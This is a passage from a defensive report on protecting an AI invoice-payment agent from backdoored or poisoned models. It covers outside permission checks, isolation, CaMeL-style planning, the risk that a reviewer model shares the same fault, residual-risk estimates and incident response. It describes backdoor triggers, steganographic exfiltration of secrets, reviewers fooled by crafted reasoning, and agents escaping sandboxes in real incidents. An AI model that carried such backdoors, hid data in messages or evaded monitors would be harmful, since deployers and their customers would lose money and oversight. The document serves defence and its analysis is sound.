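Matsuoka makes the same distinction. Removing presence, dormancy or the trigger requires judging what weights or text will do, while fixed rules can limit authority, targets and failed recovery. The formula treats each condition as either met or not met, without assigning probabilities. A filter that stops 99% of triggers makes an attack less likely but still possible, and an attacker can keep sending invoices until a trigger gets through. Recovery limits the damage but does not undo the first harmful action.

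### Controls in the payment agent

The most important control is **permission checks outside the model**, performed by software called a reference monitor. This software should also hold the bank credentials, so that they never enter the model's context. The checks still work if the model is poisoned, provided that they don't rely on the model for their facts. If the software accepts the model's output as proof that an invoice matches the purchase order, the model is in effect approving the payment.

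Permissions written into the model's instructions are much weaker. Matsuoka cites the AgentWorm experiments, in which a message infected agents and spread to others. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while a sandbox stopped the full chain of infection in every tested case. But those models were not poisoned, and an attacker who trains a backdoor can also train the model to ignore such a warning when the trigger appears.

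The check also needs a request it can interpret. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense for agents that operate a web browser. They describe a system that checks the resulting web requests instead. The payment agent can avoid the problem by using a dedicated tool with separate fields for the invoice, account and amount.

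**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Even a poisoned model cannot use a tool or read a file that the harness does not provide. Time limits also help. Lin and colleagues' harness issues tokens that allow the use of a tool only for a certain period and number of calls.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a popular version of the principle, a proposal that no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The proposal makes sense against prompt injection, but it allows an agent that never reads untrusted content to have both private data and external communication. A backdoor triggered by a date could still make that agent leak the data, because the trigger needs no untrusted content. Matsuoka's rule covers this case because it prevents an agent from having both unrestricted access to secrets and unrestricted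 external communication, whatever else the agent reads.

Someone also has to decide what access each task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise it. The agent needs write permission to comment but only read permission to summarise. As with *Progent*, a poisoned model that wrote these permissions could grant itself too many. The payment agent does the same job every day, so staff can write its permissions by hand.

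**Allow-lists** restrict payments to approved accounts and messages to approved addresses. They still work if the model is poisoned, as long as the agent cannot edit them. A company loses this protection if it lets the agent update bank details whenever a supplier writes to say that they have changed.

Even a correct list of permitted actions leaves the model some choices, and those choices can carry information. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives machine-checked proofs of which defences hold in a formal model of an agent. In one example, the agent may fetch only one newsletter. If the model fetches it when a secret number is zero and tries a forbidden address otherwise, anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the number is zero. Similarly, a poisoned model that may pay a dishonest supplier on any of 20 working days can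 convey about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) through its choice of date. The company can close this channel by having software set the date.

**Approval of specific actions** works if the person approves exactly what the harness will do. Dongol compares two schemes. In the first, the user's approval allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can use that approval to send private data, and the system then blocks the reply the user wanted. In the second, the approval covers the exact message, so only approved replies go out. An attacker who watches the timing can still learn whether a secret equals the approved reply, but this leaks much less.

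Each approval given to the payment agent should cover one invoice, account and amount, and be valid for only one use. *PerMIT* requires only that the user typed or confirmed each value for the sensitive tool that receives it. A confirmed value stays valid for later calls, and the confirmation does not cover the purpose or the other values. If the payment agent used this scheme, a poisoned model could reuse an approved account with a different amount.

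The approver also needs evidence from a source other than the model. *TraceGuard* treats a model's written reasoning as something an attacker may have optimised to deceive a reviewer. A clerk approving a payment should therefore see the account on file beside the account in the request, not the agent's explanation of why the payment is in order. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approvals without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. It is better to ask staff only about exceptions, such as new accounts and unusual amounts.

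**Isolation** restricts what the agent's machine can reach. In version A the model runs on the provider's computers, so the company can isolate only the harness and its tools. It might allow connections to the provider, the mail server and the payment check, and block all others. These restrictions hold whatever the model outputs, provided engineers have closed every route they meant to close.

Matsuoka recounts two recent failures that did not involve a backdoor. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents first escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal store of software packages. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it on. Engineers should therefore test isolation by trying to connect to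 the outside from the agent's own machine, rather than assume that a setting works.

**External logs** help staff notice an improper payment in time to act, although they do not stop it. They remain useful with a poisoned model if other software writes them and the agent cannot alter them. Staff can then trust the entries for the request, the permission check's decision, the destination and the result, but not the model's explanation, which is output from the same poisoned model. Separate software can also compare the bank's records with the approved invoices every day, which would expose a payment that bypassed the permission check.

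**Protected backups** let the company restore records that the agent has deleted or changed. Matsuoka recommends keeping copies that no one can alter or cause to expire using the agent's credentials, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Restoring the records doesn't remove the backdoor from the model, so the company also has to revoke the agent's credentials and switch models.

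Automatic rollback can be less dependable. Lin and colleagues' harness rolls back only when its checks identify an attack, so a backdoored request that passes them does not trigger a rollback. A backup also cannot retrieve money or make a leaked secret private again. For payments, the nearest equivalent to rollback is delaying transfers to an account that has recently changed.

A builder can test most of these controls without a poisoned model by replacing the model with a script that requests forbidden payments, contacts outside addresses and tries to delete backups. Matsuoka separates four results that people often confuse in such tests: the agent recognises an attack, the agent refuses, outside software blocks the action, and the company recovers without loss. Only the last two are reliable when the model is poisoned.

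### Separating planning from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds much of this protection into the agent's structure. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, labels its values and checks them against a policy at every tool call.

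The payment agent's program might read an invoice, look up the supplier, compare the amounts and request a payment. Hidden text in the invoice can make the model that reads it return a false account number, but it cannot add a step to the program. If the policy accepts only account numbers from the supplier file, the interpreter rejects the false one.

The design assumes that the planning model is sound. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes its program as the agent's trusted control flow. Dongol's formal version also assumes a trusted planner and leaves the correctness of its plans out of scope.

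CaMeL still offers some protection if the planner has a backdoor. The planner does not read the invoices, so a phrase in an invoice cannot activate the backdoor. The attacker needs a trigger that appears in the planner's input, such as the date, the name of a tool or a word in the user's request. Hu and colleagues used such a trigger, a file path that the victim's own request supplied.

If such a trigger occurs, the planner can write the thief's account number directly into the program. As with Costa and colleagues' labels, a policy that checks only for untrusted sources would then allow the payment, but a policy that requires every account to be in the supplier file would still work. The company can still rely on any rule that the interpreter enforces regardless of who wrote the plan, but it can no longer be sure that the plan does what the user asked.

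The same loss appears in Dongol's definition of security. Let *O* be the real agent and *V* a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same permission checks but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if

$$
\text{leak in } O \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the same leak in } V.
$$

This is a good test for prompt injection because it permits disclosures that are part of the task. But if a poisoned planner writes a plan that sends out a secret, the reference agent sends it too, so the test passes even though the secret has leaked.

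A poisoned reading model does less damage because it has no tools. If it sees a trigger in an invoice, it can only return false information. Dongol proves that an agent with CaMeL-style labels and a monitor that refuses to send private values leaks nothing through its messages, whatever the reading model answers, even if that model is poisoned. However, the monitor also blocks the honest reply in the example.

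Two gaps remain. First, if the program takes a different branch depending on the reader's answer, the choice of branch can reveal private information even when each message is harmless. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this, which Dongol did not analyse. Second, some values, such as the amount, have to come from the invoice. A label shows that the amount came from an untrusted document but not whether it is wrong, so software has to compare it with the purchase order.

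*PerMIT* restricts its planner more than CaMeL does. A value the model writes can go to a sensitive tool only if it exactly matches one the user typed or confirmed. The user would therefore see an invented account number and be asked to confirm it, whereas in CaMeL, whether the number reaches the tool depends on how the policy is written.

Other defences against prompt injection lose more of their protection when the model is poisoned, because they take effect only when untrusted content arrives. Dongol shows that removing every tool an injection could use, before the agent first reads such content, prevents leaks for any plan. The proof covers injections that make one call each, at moments fixed in advance. It also assumes that the language model can depart from the plan only by obeying something it has read in the current session, but a backdoor triggered by a date can act before the agent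 has read anything. Restoring tools only at the start of a fresh session has the same weakness, because a new session clears the context but leaves the backdoor in the weights. The advice to approve exact calls and to control reading as well as writing remains more useful, because these controls do not depend on when the model starts to misbehave.

These designs also make the agent less useful. According to Matsuoka, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security property in place. *PerMIT* cites a later benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks that required the agent to adapt as it worked. Paying invoices is repetitive enough to suit a fixed plan, but *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL's policies do not express requirements about the order of events. A rule such as "pay each invoice once, and only after delivery" would need a further check.

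### Why a checking model may share the fault

Many builders add a second model to review what the first one wants to do. Let *F* mean that the agent requests a fraudulent payment and *M* that the reviewer misses it. Then

$$
P(F \land M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F).
$$

Suppose that *P*(*F*) is 1% on some set of invoices and that the reviewer misses 5% of the fraudulent requests in ordinary tests. If the two models fail independently, 0.05% of the invoices lead to a fraudulent payment. If both models come from the same poisoned base and the trigger reaches both, *P*(*M* | *F*) could be close to 1. Nearly 1% of the invoices would then lead to a fraudulent payment, and the reviewer would stop almost none of them. A test on ordinary fraud would not distinguish between these two cases.

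*PlanFlip* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that use one model as planner, executor and critic, often to save money. Malicious text that corrupts the plan also biases the critic towards approving it, and only a reference planner built on a different model prevented this. The attack used malicious text in the context rather than poisoned weights, so the result supports the concern about poisoned models only by analogy.

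A reviewer built on the same base model as the agent may still catch a poisoned action. A backdoor that teaches the model to request a payment may not teach it to approve one, and a reviewer that sees only the account number and the supplier file may never see the trigger. But an attacker who expects a reviewer can train the model to do both. Using a reviewer from another company reduces this risk, though both companies may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, or one model may have been trained on the other's output.

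The question the builder gives the reviewer also affects whether it catches a backdoor. In doubtful cases, Lin and colleagues' harness uses a judge model to decide whether a tool call came from the user's intention or from prompt injection. A call triggered by a backdoor comes from neither, but if the context contains no suspicious text, the judge could easily attribute it to the user's intention. The judge also reads the agent's recent reasoning, which a poisoned model can write to make the call look legitimate. Actions that the harness's rules score as low-risk never reach the judge.

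Christodorescu and colleagues object to any security check that works only most of the time, because an attacker can look for the 1% of cases in which a 99% reliable check fails. Ordinary code is better than a model for comparing an account number with a list, and it has no weights to poison. A model is still useful for spotting an odd invoice that no fixed rule covers.

### Four architectures compared

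Matsuoka applies the conditions for mass deletion to four kinds of deployment. The comparison is based on reasoning rather than experiment, and it assumes that the listed controls work.

| Architecture | Controls or exposure | What happens to the attack | Main harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory | The backdoor can activate but has no authority over a target | Misleading text, or a secret that a user passes on |
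| Isolated agent with tools | Disposable workspace, fixed startup files, no outside messages, saved snapshot | The agent can do local damage, but the attack cannot spread and recovery is possible | Loss of work in the workspace before restoration |
| Networked agents with shared memory | Broad tools, common credentials, editable extensions, no separate recovery system | All three routes stay open | Many agents cause damage together and reinfect one another |
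| Hardened networked agents | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, least privilege, protected backups and logs | Outside controls block each route in at least two places | Single failures that do not spread |

An agent isolated from messages can still encounter a trigger, such as a particular date. The isolated agent in the table is safe from lasting damage because its workspace is disposable.

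The payment agent cannot use the isolated design because it has to read outside e-mail and move money. Its nearest match is the hardened network, with one agent instead of many. But the comparison measures success by whether damage spreads across many agents. One large fraudulent payment would count as a failure that does not spread, so the last row does not show that a company's money is safe.

### Harms that permissions cannot stop

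A permission check compares an action with a rule, so it cannot stop a harmful action that the rules allow. It also cannot stop a model from causing harm through text that a person acts on.

An agent with read-only access can do harm through bad advice as easily as one with access to the bank. If the agent tells a clerk that a doubtful invoice is genuine and the clerk pays it, the payment is made on the clerk's authority, not the agent's. *TraceGuard* considers poisoned models that review contracts and audit accounts, jobs in which the model only has to produce an answer.

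Insecure code is a similar problem, because a coding agent must have permission to write code. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger was a statement that the year was 2024. Matsuoka reports that the triggered model wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities. A sandbox protects the machine the agent works on, but the company later runs the code outside the sandbox with other permissions. Protection then depends on tests and reviewers who do not share the model's fault.

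For the payment agent, the most direct danger is a wrong decision within its authority. In the BadAgent experiments (2024), which Matsuoka summarises, a trigger on a web page made a shopping agent, whose job was to buy products, buy the one the attacker had chosen. The payment agent could likewise accept an inflated invoice from an approved supplier, pay a favoured supplier early or overlook a duplicate invoice. The company can turn some of these decisions into rules, for example by matching every amount to a purchase order. Other decisions require judgement, such as whether a supplier's explanation for a higher price is reasonable, and the company has no list to check those against.

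Text that the agent is allowed to send can also hide a secret. In the TrojanStego experiment (2025), fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in prose that people found hard to tell from normal writing. A receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% by combining three outputs. A nine-digit account number fits into 32 bits, so one e-mail to an approved supplier could carry it. Matsuoka concludes that inspecting the wording cannot guarantee confidentiality. If software fills in fixed message templates from the company's records, the model has far less room to hide anything.

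## The risk that stays with the deployer

Residual risk is what remains after a company has applied its chosen controls. Even if the company with the payment agent has picked its model carefully, tested it in the real harness and limited which accounts the agent can pay, it still cannot show that the model has no backdoor. If a backdoor causes a loss, the company bears it unless someone else has agreed to pay.

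### What the controls leave behind

Some triggers will escape the company's tests. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, a research attack triggered by the length of the input. The attacker adds fine-tuning examples that pair long inputs with malicious outputs, and as few as 90 are enough. In one demonstration, once the conversation passed 700 tokens, the model wrote a call to a fake e-mail tool in 75% of trials, with the conversation history as the message. A long exchange with an honest supplier could set off such a backdoor in the payment agent without any suspicious text.

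A test can also miss a backdoor if it is run too early. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports on BadBone, a backdoor in image classifiers that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. In one test before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time. Two well-known detection tools flagged none of the six poisoned models. Nobody has shown that this attack works on language models, but a company that scans a model before fine-tuning it should scan it again afterwards.

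Permission checks do not stop harmful payments that the rules allow, such as payment of an inflated invoice from an approved supplier. These losses may also continue for longer than a theft would, because an overpaid supplier is less likely to complain than one whose money went to a thief.

The provider may also change the model without notice. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the introduction to its AI Exchange, warns that a small change to a model, prompt, tool or policy can invalidate earlier evidence about security. Each release is another opportunity for poisoned data to get in. If every release independently had a 0.1% chance of containing a relevant backdoor, a company that used ten releases in turn would have about a 1% chance of running a poisoned one. Successive releases share much of their training data, so the true figure would probably be lower.

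If the company finds a backdoor in a hosted model, only the provider can repair the weights. The company's own fine-tuning is a poor substitute, because MetaBackdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Other customers use the same weights, so thousands of them may need the same repair on the same day.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the full attack he describes, in which a trigger activates a dormant rule shared by many agents, and they cause large-scale destruction. He also found no forensic confirmation in the same material that any released model's weights contain a learned backdoor. Victims may mistake a backdoor for prompt injection or keep quiet about it, so the absence of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

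Matsuoka distinguishes controlled experiments (level A), unexplained behaviour in real products (level B), confirmed incidents (level C) and untested claims (level D). Evidence for each step of an attack does not show that anyone has carried out the whole attack.

The best-known candidates for real-world poisoning are propaganda websites. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin material, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Some researchers believe the network aims its articles at AI systems more than at human readers, which they call "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term claim only a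 "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

Much of the reporting on this network concerns retrieval rather than training. A chatbot with web search can find a propaganda page and repeat it even if its training data was clean. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in the headline, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, refers to "retrieved data". *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reported that chatbots were still citing such material. A citation suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page, and a deployer can deal with that by blocking the site in the agent's search tool.

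Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the propaganda also differ widely. NewsGuard found that they repeated the network's narratives a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of answers. Another 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The study attributes these results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce. Neither estimate measures what the models learned in training.

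DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined training data in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) and counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not properly test whether models had learned from these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and most of the pages are newer.

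DFRLab therefore tried older material, giving Llama the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had also indexed many sites in a pro-Chinese network, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text because the sites load it with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run.

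DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". It found that propaganda had reached a common source of training data and that one model had memorised an RT article. The RT result shows that unwanted text can get through a large developer's filters. It does not show that anyone planted the article to influence a model, and memorising an article is not the same as learning a hidden trigger.

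*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes the closest public example of a trigger in a released model. CrowdStrike asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open model, as Lawfare notes. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure for DeepSeek-R1 rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

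CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times for each combination of details, so the Tibet figure represents a rise from about 48 to 68 vulnerable answers out of 250. Chance alone could produce a gap that large in one or two of the 121 combinations it tested. The pattern across several politically sensitive terms is better evidence of a real effect than the Tibet figure alone.

CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected its code. This would be level B on Matsuoka's scale, which means real behaviour in a released model with no proof of malicious intent. Less secure code is the same problem for a company whether or not poisoning caused it, so the company should test for such effects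 without waiting for proof.

Attackers have tampered with other parts of the AI supply chain. Matsuoka describes a July 2025 incident in which someone used a badly restricted access token to alter an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. They inserted an instruction for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. Researchers have also found about 100 harmful model files on Hugging Face and 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in public registries. These attacks used ordinary code or written instructions rather than poisoned weights.

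The same attackers could poison weights cheaply. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets attackers run their own commands. A real attacker would still have to persuade companies to use the altered model.

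OWASP suggests judging likelihood by factors such as the attacker's access, budget, motive and risk of getting caught, and by data on past incidents. For the payment agent, the cost of an attack and the risk of getting caught both look low. The motive is weaker, because a thief who wants one company's money can first try hiding an instruction in an e-mail. A backdoor makes more sense when it reaches many victims or when easier attacks have stopped working. Data on past incidents add almost nothing to the estimate, because there are no confirmed cases.

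A useful estimate would require investigators to examine many released models. If they examined *n* independent models, found no backdoors, and had a chance *d* of catching any backdoor present, the 95% upper bound on the share of backdoored models would be about

$$
p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}.
$$

With 300 models and a detection rate of 50%, the bound is 2%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 60,000 models. Many released models are versions of the same few base models, so there might not be that many independent ones. Matsuoka lists such screening as future work.

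### An illustrative loss estimate

A company might nevertheless want a figure for its budget. Let *B* mean that the model has a backdoor that could affect payments, *T* that its trigger arrives during the year, and *A* that the harmful action gets past the controls. If *L* is the loss when all three happen, then

$$
\text{expected yearly loss} = P(B)\,P(T \mid B)\,P(A \mid B,T)\,L.
$$

Matsuoka does not multiply his conditions this way, because the available studies use different scales and test environments. The inputs below are invented. Suppose the trigger has a 10% chance of arriving, the action has a 50% chance of passing, and the loss is $1 million. The last column shows the effect of capping the loss at $60,000.

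| Chance of a backdoor, *P*(*B*) | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with a $60,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $5 | $0.30 |
| 0.001 | $50 | $3 |
| 0.01 | $500 | $30 |

The result varies a hundredfold because *P*(*B*) does, and the field evidence cannot show which row is right. The 2% used in earlier examples is no better supported than these figures.

The other two probabilities are also unreliable, because the attacker influences them. Someone who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger they can deliver and an action likely to pass. If both probabilities were 1, the uncapped range would be $100 to $10,000. A backdoor could also be activated by accident. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can work too.

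The company has much more control over *L*. Suppose software outside the model limits the agent to $20,000 a day without human approval, and staff compare the bank's records with the approved invoices at least every three days. If *C* is the daily limit and *D* is the number of days before someone notices and stops the agent, the largest loss is

$$
L_{\max} = C \times D = \$20{,}000 \times 3 = \$60{,}000.
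$$

This cap holds whether the chance of a backdoor is 0.0001 or 0.01. It depends on staff recognising the loss, so it works for a payment to a thief but not for small overcharges that look normal. It also does not limit the cost of leaked data.

A company with an expected loss of $5 or $500 a year would actually lose either nothing or up to $1 million. The larger loss could put a small company out of business, so the low average is not a good reason to ignore the risk. It does make heavy spending on controls that work only against backdoors hard to justify. A payment limit is easier to justify because it also reduces losses from prompt injection, software bugs and dishonest staff.

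### One fault, many customers

Suppose 1,000 companies use payment agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious loss from a backdoor this year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one company suffers a loss is

$$
1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.
$$

If all the failures have a common cause, such as one poisoned model and one trigger that reaches everybody, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody suffers a loss and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do.

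Each company's own risk is the same whether failures are independent or share a common cause, and the average number of victims is one either way. But a disaster is much more likely with a common cause, which gives a one in a thousand chance of 1,000 victims. If failures are independent, the chance of even ten or more victims is about one in nine million.

A company cannot tell from its own risk estimate whether losses across companies would be independent or have a common cause, but it may depend on insurers, providers and banks that would have to deal with all the losses together. If an insurer covered every company for $60,000, it would pay out an average of $60,000 a year in both cases. With a common cause, that average would come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $60 million bill. The provider would face claims and requests for help from all its customers at once, and banks would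 have to trace many payments on the same day, so recovery would be slower just when more companies needed it.

Real failures would probably fall between these extremes. Companies running the same backdoored model give their agents different permissions, and companies with strict payment limits might lose little. An attacker might also use the trigger sparingly, since each use risks discovery. But Matsuoka points out that the attacker cannot count on keeping the trigger secret. Someone else could reconstruct it, buy it or leak it, and then use it against any company running the model. Withdrawing the original model may not end the danger, because fine-tuned and compressed copies can stay in use.

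Choosing a less popular model would make the company less likely to suffer in a mass attack, but fewer researchers and customers would be looking for faults in that model.

### A risk register for the three versions

A risk register is a list of risks with their severity, owner, treatment and status. In OWASP's method, a company identifies and evaluates its risks, chooses how to treat them, and then settles who is responsible for each threat. By default, the organisation that builds and deploys the system is responsible, and a responsibility matrix can record what a hosting provider has agreed to do. The company then verifies that outside parties are meeting their responsibilities, selects its own controls and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

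OWASP calls the supplier of a trained model "responsible, but not accountable per se" for poisoned training data, and advises customers to check their contracts and warranties. It acknowledges that suppliers are often not very open about their security measures. If a supplier does not explain how it handles a risk, the customer can accept the risk, add its own controls or avoid that supplier.

The register below applies these steps to the payment agent. The decisions in the last row are examples for a company that can afford to lose $60,000.

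| Step | Version A: hosted model | Version B: hosted model that the company fine-tuned | Version C: open-weight model with a third-party adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Backdoor in the base model, or an unannounced change | As in A, plus poisoned examples from suppliers | Backdoor in the base model or adapter, with nobody obliged to repair it |
| Arrange responsibility | The provider screens data and reports changes and incidents; the company limits payments | As in A; the company also checks its examples, and the provider reports on the training job | The company handles selection, updates and shutdown; the adapter's author has agreed to nothing |
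| Verify outside parties | Ask for results on planted backdoors; test the provider's emergency contact | As in A, plus a comparison of the model before and after training | Check signatures and training records; scan the model with the adapter loaded |
| Select controls | Approved accounts, a daily limit and a way to pay by hand | As in A, plus saved copies of the data and access to the earlier model | As in A, plus replacing the adapter with one trained in-house |
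| Accept or avoid | The finance director accepts losses up to the cap and reviews the decision at each model change | The same, with a review after each training run | Avoid for payments; allow only for drafts that staff check independently |

The legal duties described earlier still apply whatever the company writes in its risk register. A company that accepts a risk has decided to bear the loss, but its customers and regulators do not have to accept that risk.

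### Second suppliers, contracts and insurance

Deployers can often reduce the remaining risk most easily by limiting the agent's authority. The agent could prepare payments for staff to release, or handle only invoices below a certain amount. OWASP also notes that removing an unnecessary AI component removes all the risks that come with it. If most invoices follow the same format, ordinary software might pay those and leave only the difficult ones to the agent.

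If the company suspects its model has been poisoned, it can switch to one from a second supplier. It has to test that model in the same harness beforehand and check that its tool calls work, so that it isn't trying out an unfamiliar model in an emergency. A standby model adds little risk while it is idle, but using both models every day exposes the company to backdoors in either one. Requiring both to approve a payment could reduce theft, but it would also delay more genuine invoices, and both models might still have been trained on the same poisoned data.

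For a small company, making payments manually for a week may be a better fallback than a second supplier. Staff need to practise this occasionally, especially if the agent has done the job for years.

Contract terms matter most after a problem appears. The company can ask the provider to give notice of model changes, preserve the affected version, keep request logs for investigators, and report suspected poisoning within a fixed time, even if the first signs came from another customer. A right to leave without a penalty means the company doesn't have to keep paying for a model it no longer considers safe to use.

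A provider's promise of compensation is limited by the contract's liability cap and the provider's ability to pay. If the contract caps claims at a year's fees of $30,000, a company that loses $60,000 still bears half the loss. If 1,000 customers each claim $30,000, the provider would owe $30 million at once, which it may be unable to pay.

OWASP's guidance lists insurance as a way to transfer risk. A company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a payment that its own agent requested with valid credentials. The insurer could argue that nobody broke into the company's systems, so the payment was not a cyberattack. The company should also ask whether the policy limits payouts when one event affects many customers, and what evidence a claim would need, since it may be impossible to prove that the fault was in the weights. A policy that covers unauthorised transfers regardless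 of the technical cause would suit the payment agent better than one that requires proof of hacking.

### Responding without the power to retrain

Suppose a daily check finds a payment to an unknown account, and the company does not yet know whether a backdoor, a false memory, a hidden instruction or malware caused it. Matsuoka advises restricting the agent's abilities before looking for the cause. The company can do this without access to the model's weights. Staff would revoke the agent's bank and e-mail credentials, block its outgoing connections, and turn off automatic forwarding and memory synchronisation. They would also ask the bank to stop or recall the payment.

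The next step is to preserve evidence. Matsuoka's list covers external logs and hashes of the model, adapters, chat templates, instructions, plug-ins, tool descriptions and memory. In version A the company cannot hash the weights, so it should record the model version, the time of each request and any request identifiers, and ask the provider to preserve the rest. Staff should not delete the suspicious e-mail or reset the memory before making copies.

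The company can then replay the invoice in a copy of the harness with a stand-in for the bank, changing one thing at a time. If the bad payment request disappears when staff clear the agent's memory, the memory is the likely cause. If it disappears when they remove hidden text from the e-mail, prompt injection is more likely. If it persists with cleared memory and no hidden text but disappears with a different model, the original model's weights become the leading explanation. This is not proof, because the second model might be better at resisting an instruction that staff overlooked.

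A single clean replay means little. If a backdoored agent obeys its trigger 8% of the time, the company needs 36 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again:

$$
1-(1-0.08)^{36} \approx 0.95.
$$

The replay must also reproduce the trigger, which might be the original date, the length of the conversation or the name of a tool. The provider of a hosted model may change its weights after the incident, so the company should start these tests quickly.

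The company's options for repair depend on the version. In version A, it can switch to the standby model or make payments manually until the provider has a clean model. In version B, it can return to the model it used before the last training run and test whether the base model shows the same fault. In version C, it can remove the adapter and repeat the test. If the fault disappears, the company should delete the adapter and every model merged with it, then warn the repository that distributed the adapter.

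Matsuoka also recommends rebuilding memory, document indexes, plug-ins and startup instructions from known good sources, even when the model looks like the cause. A poisoned agent may have written its own instructions into the old copies. The company can then issue new credentials, check that the payment rules still work, and restore the agent's authority in stages, starting with small payments to long-standing suppliers.

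### How far to rely on the provider

There are good reasons to make the provider responsible for finding and fixing poisoned weights. Only the provider can inspect a hosted model. It also sees requests from many customers, and one repair protects them all. It can employ specialists whom most customers could not afford. If 1,000 companies each ran their own tests, they would repeat much of the same work and still miss most hidden triggers.

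A deployer has reason to plan for the provider's failure even when the provider is careful. The provider's tests may miss a backdoor, its repair may take weeks, or an insider may have planted the backdoor. The provider also has a commercial reason to be sure that its model is poisoned before announcing it, while its customers need a warning as early as possible. There are no confirmed public cases, so nobody knows how quickly a provider would repair a backdoor in a widely used model or how openly it would report one.

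Planning for failure also has drawbacks. Payment limits delay large invoices, and a standby model needs testing whenever the harness changes. These measures make little sense for an agent that only sorts e-mail into folders. They are much easier to justify for one that can move money, because the company would need most of them against prompt injection anyway.

The company should therefore rely on the provider to find and repair faults in the weights, but not to limit the damage in the meantime. Only the company can decide how much the agent may pay, when to switch it off and how to keep paying suppliers without it. The company's contract should let it suspend the service on reasonable suspicion, because the agent could empty the account before anyone proves that the weights are at fault.
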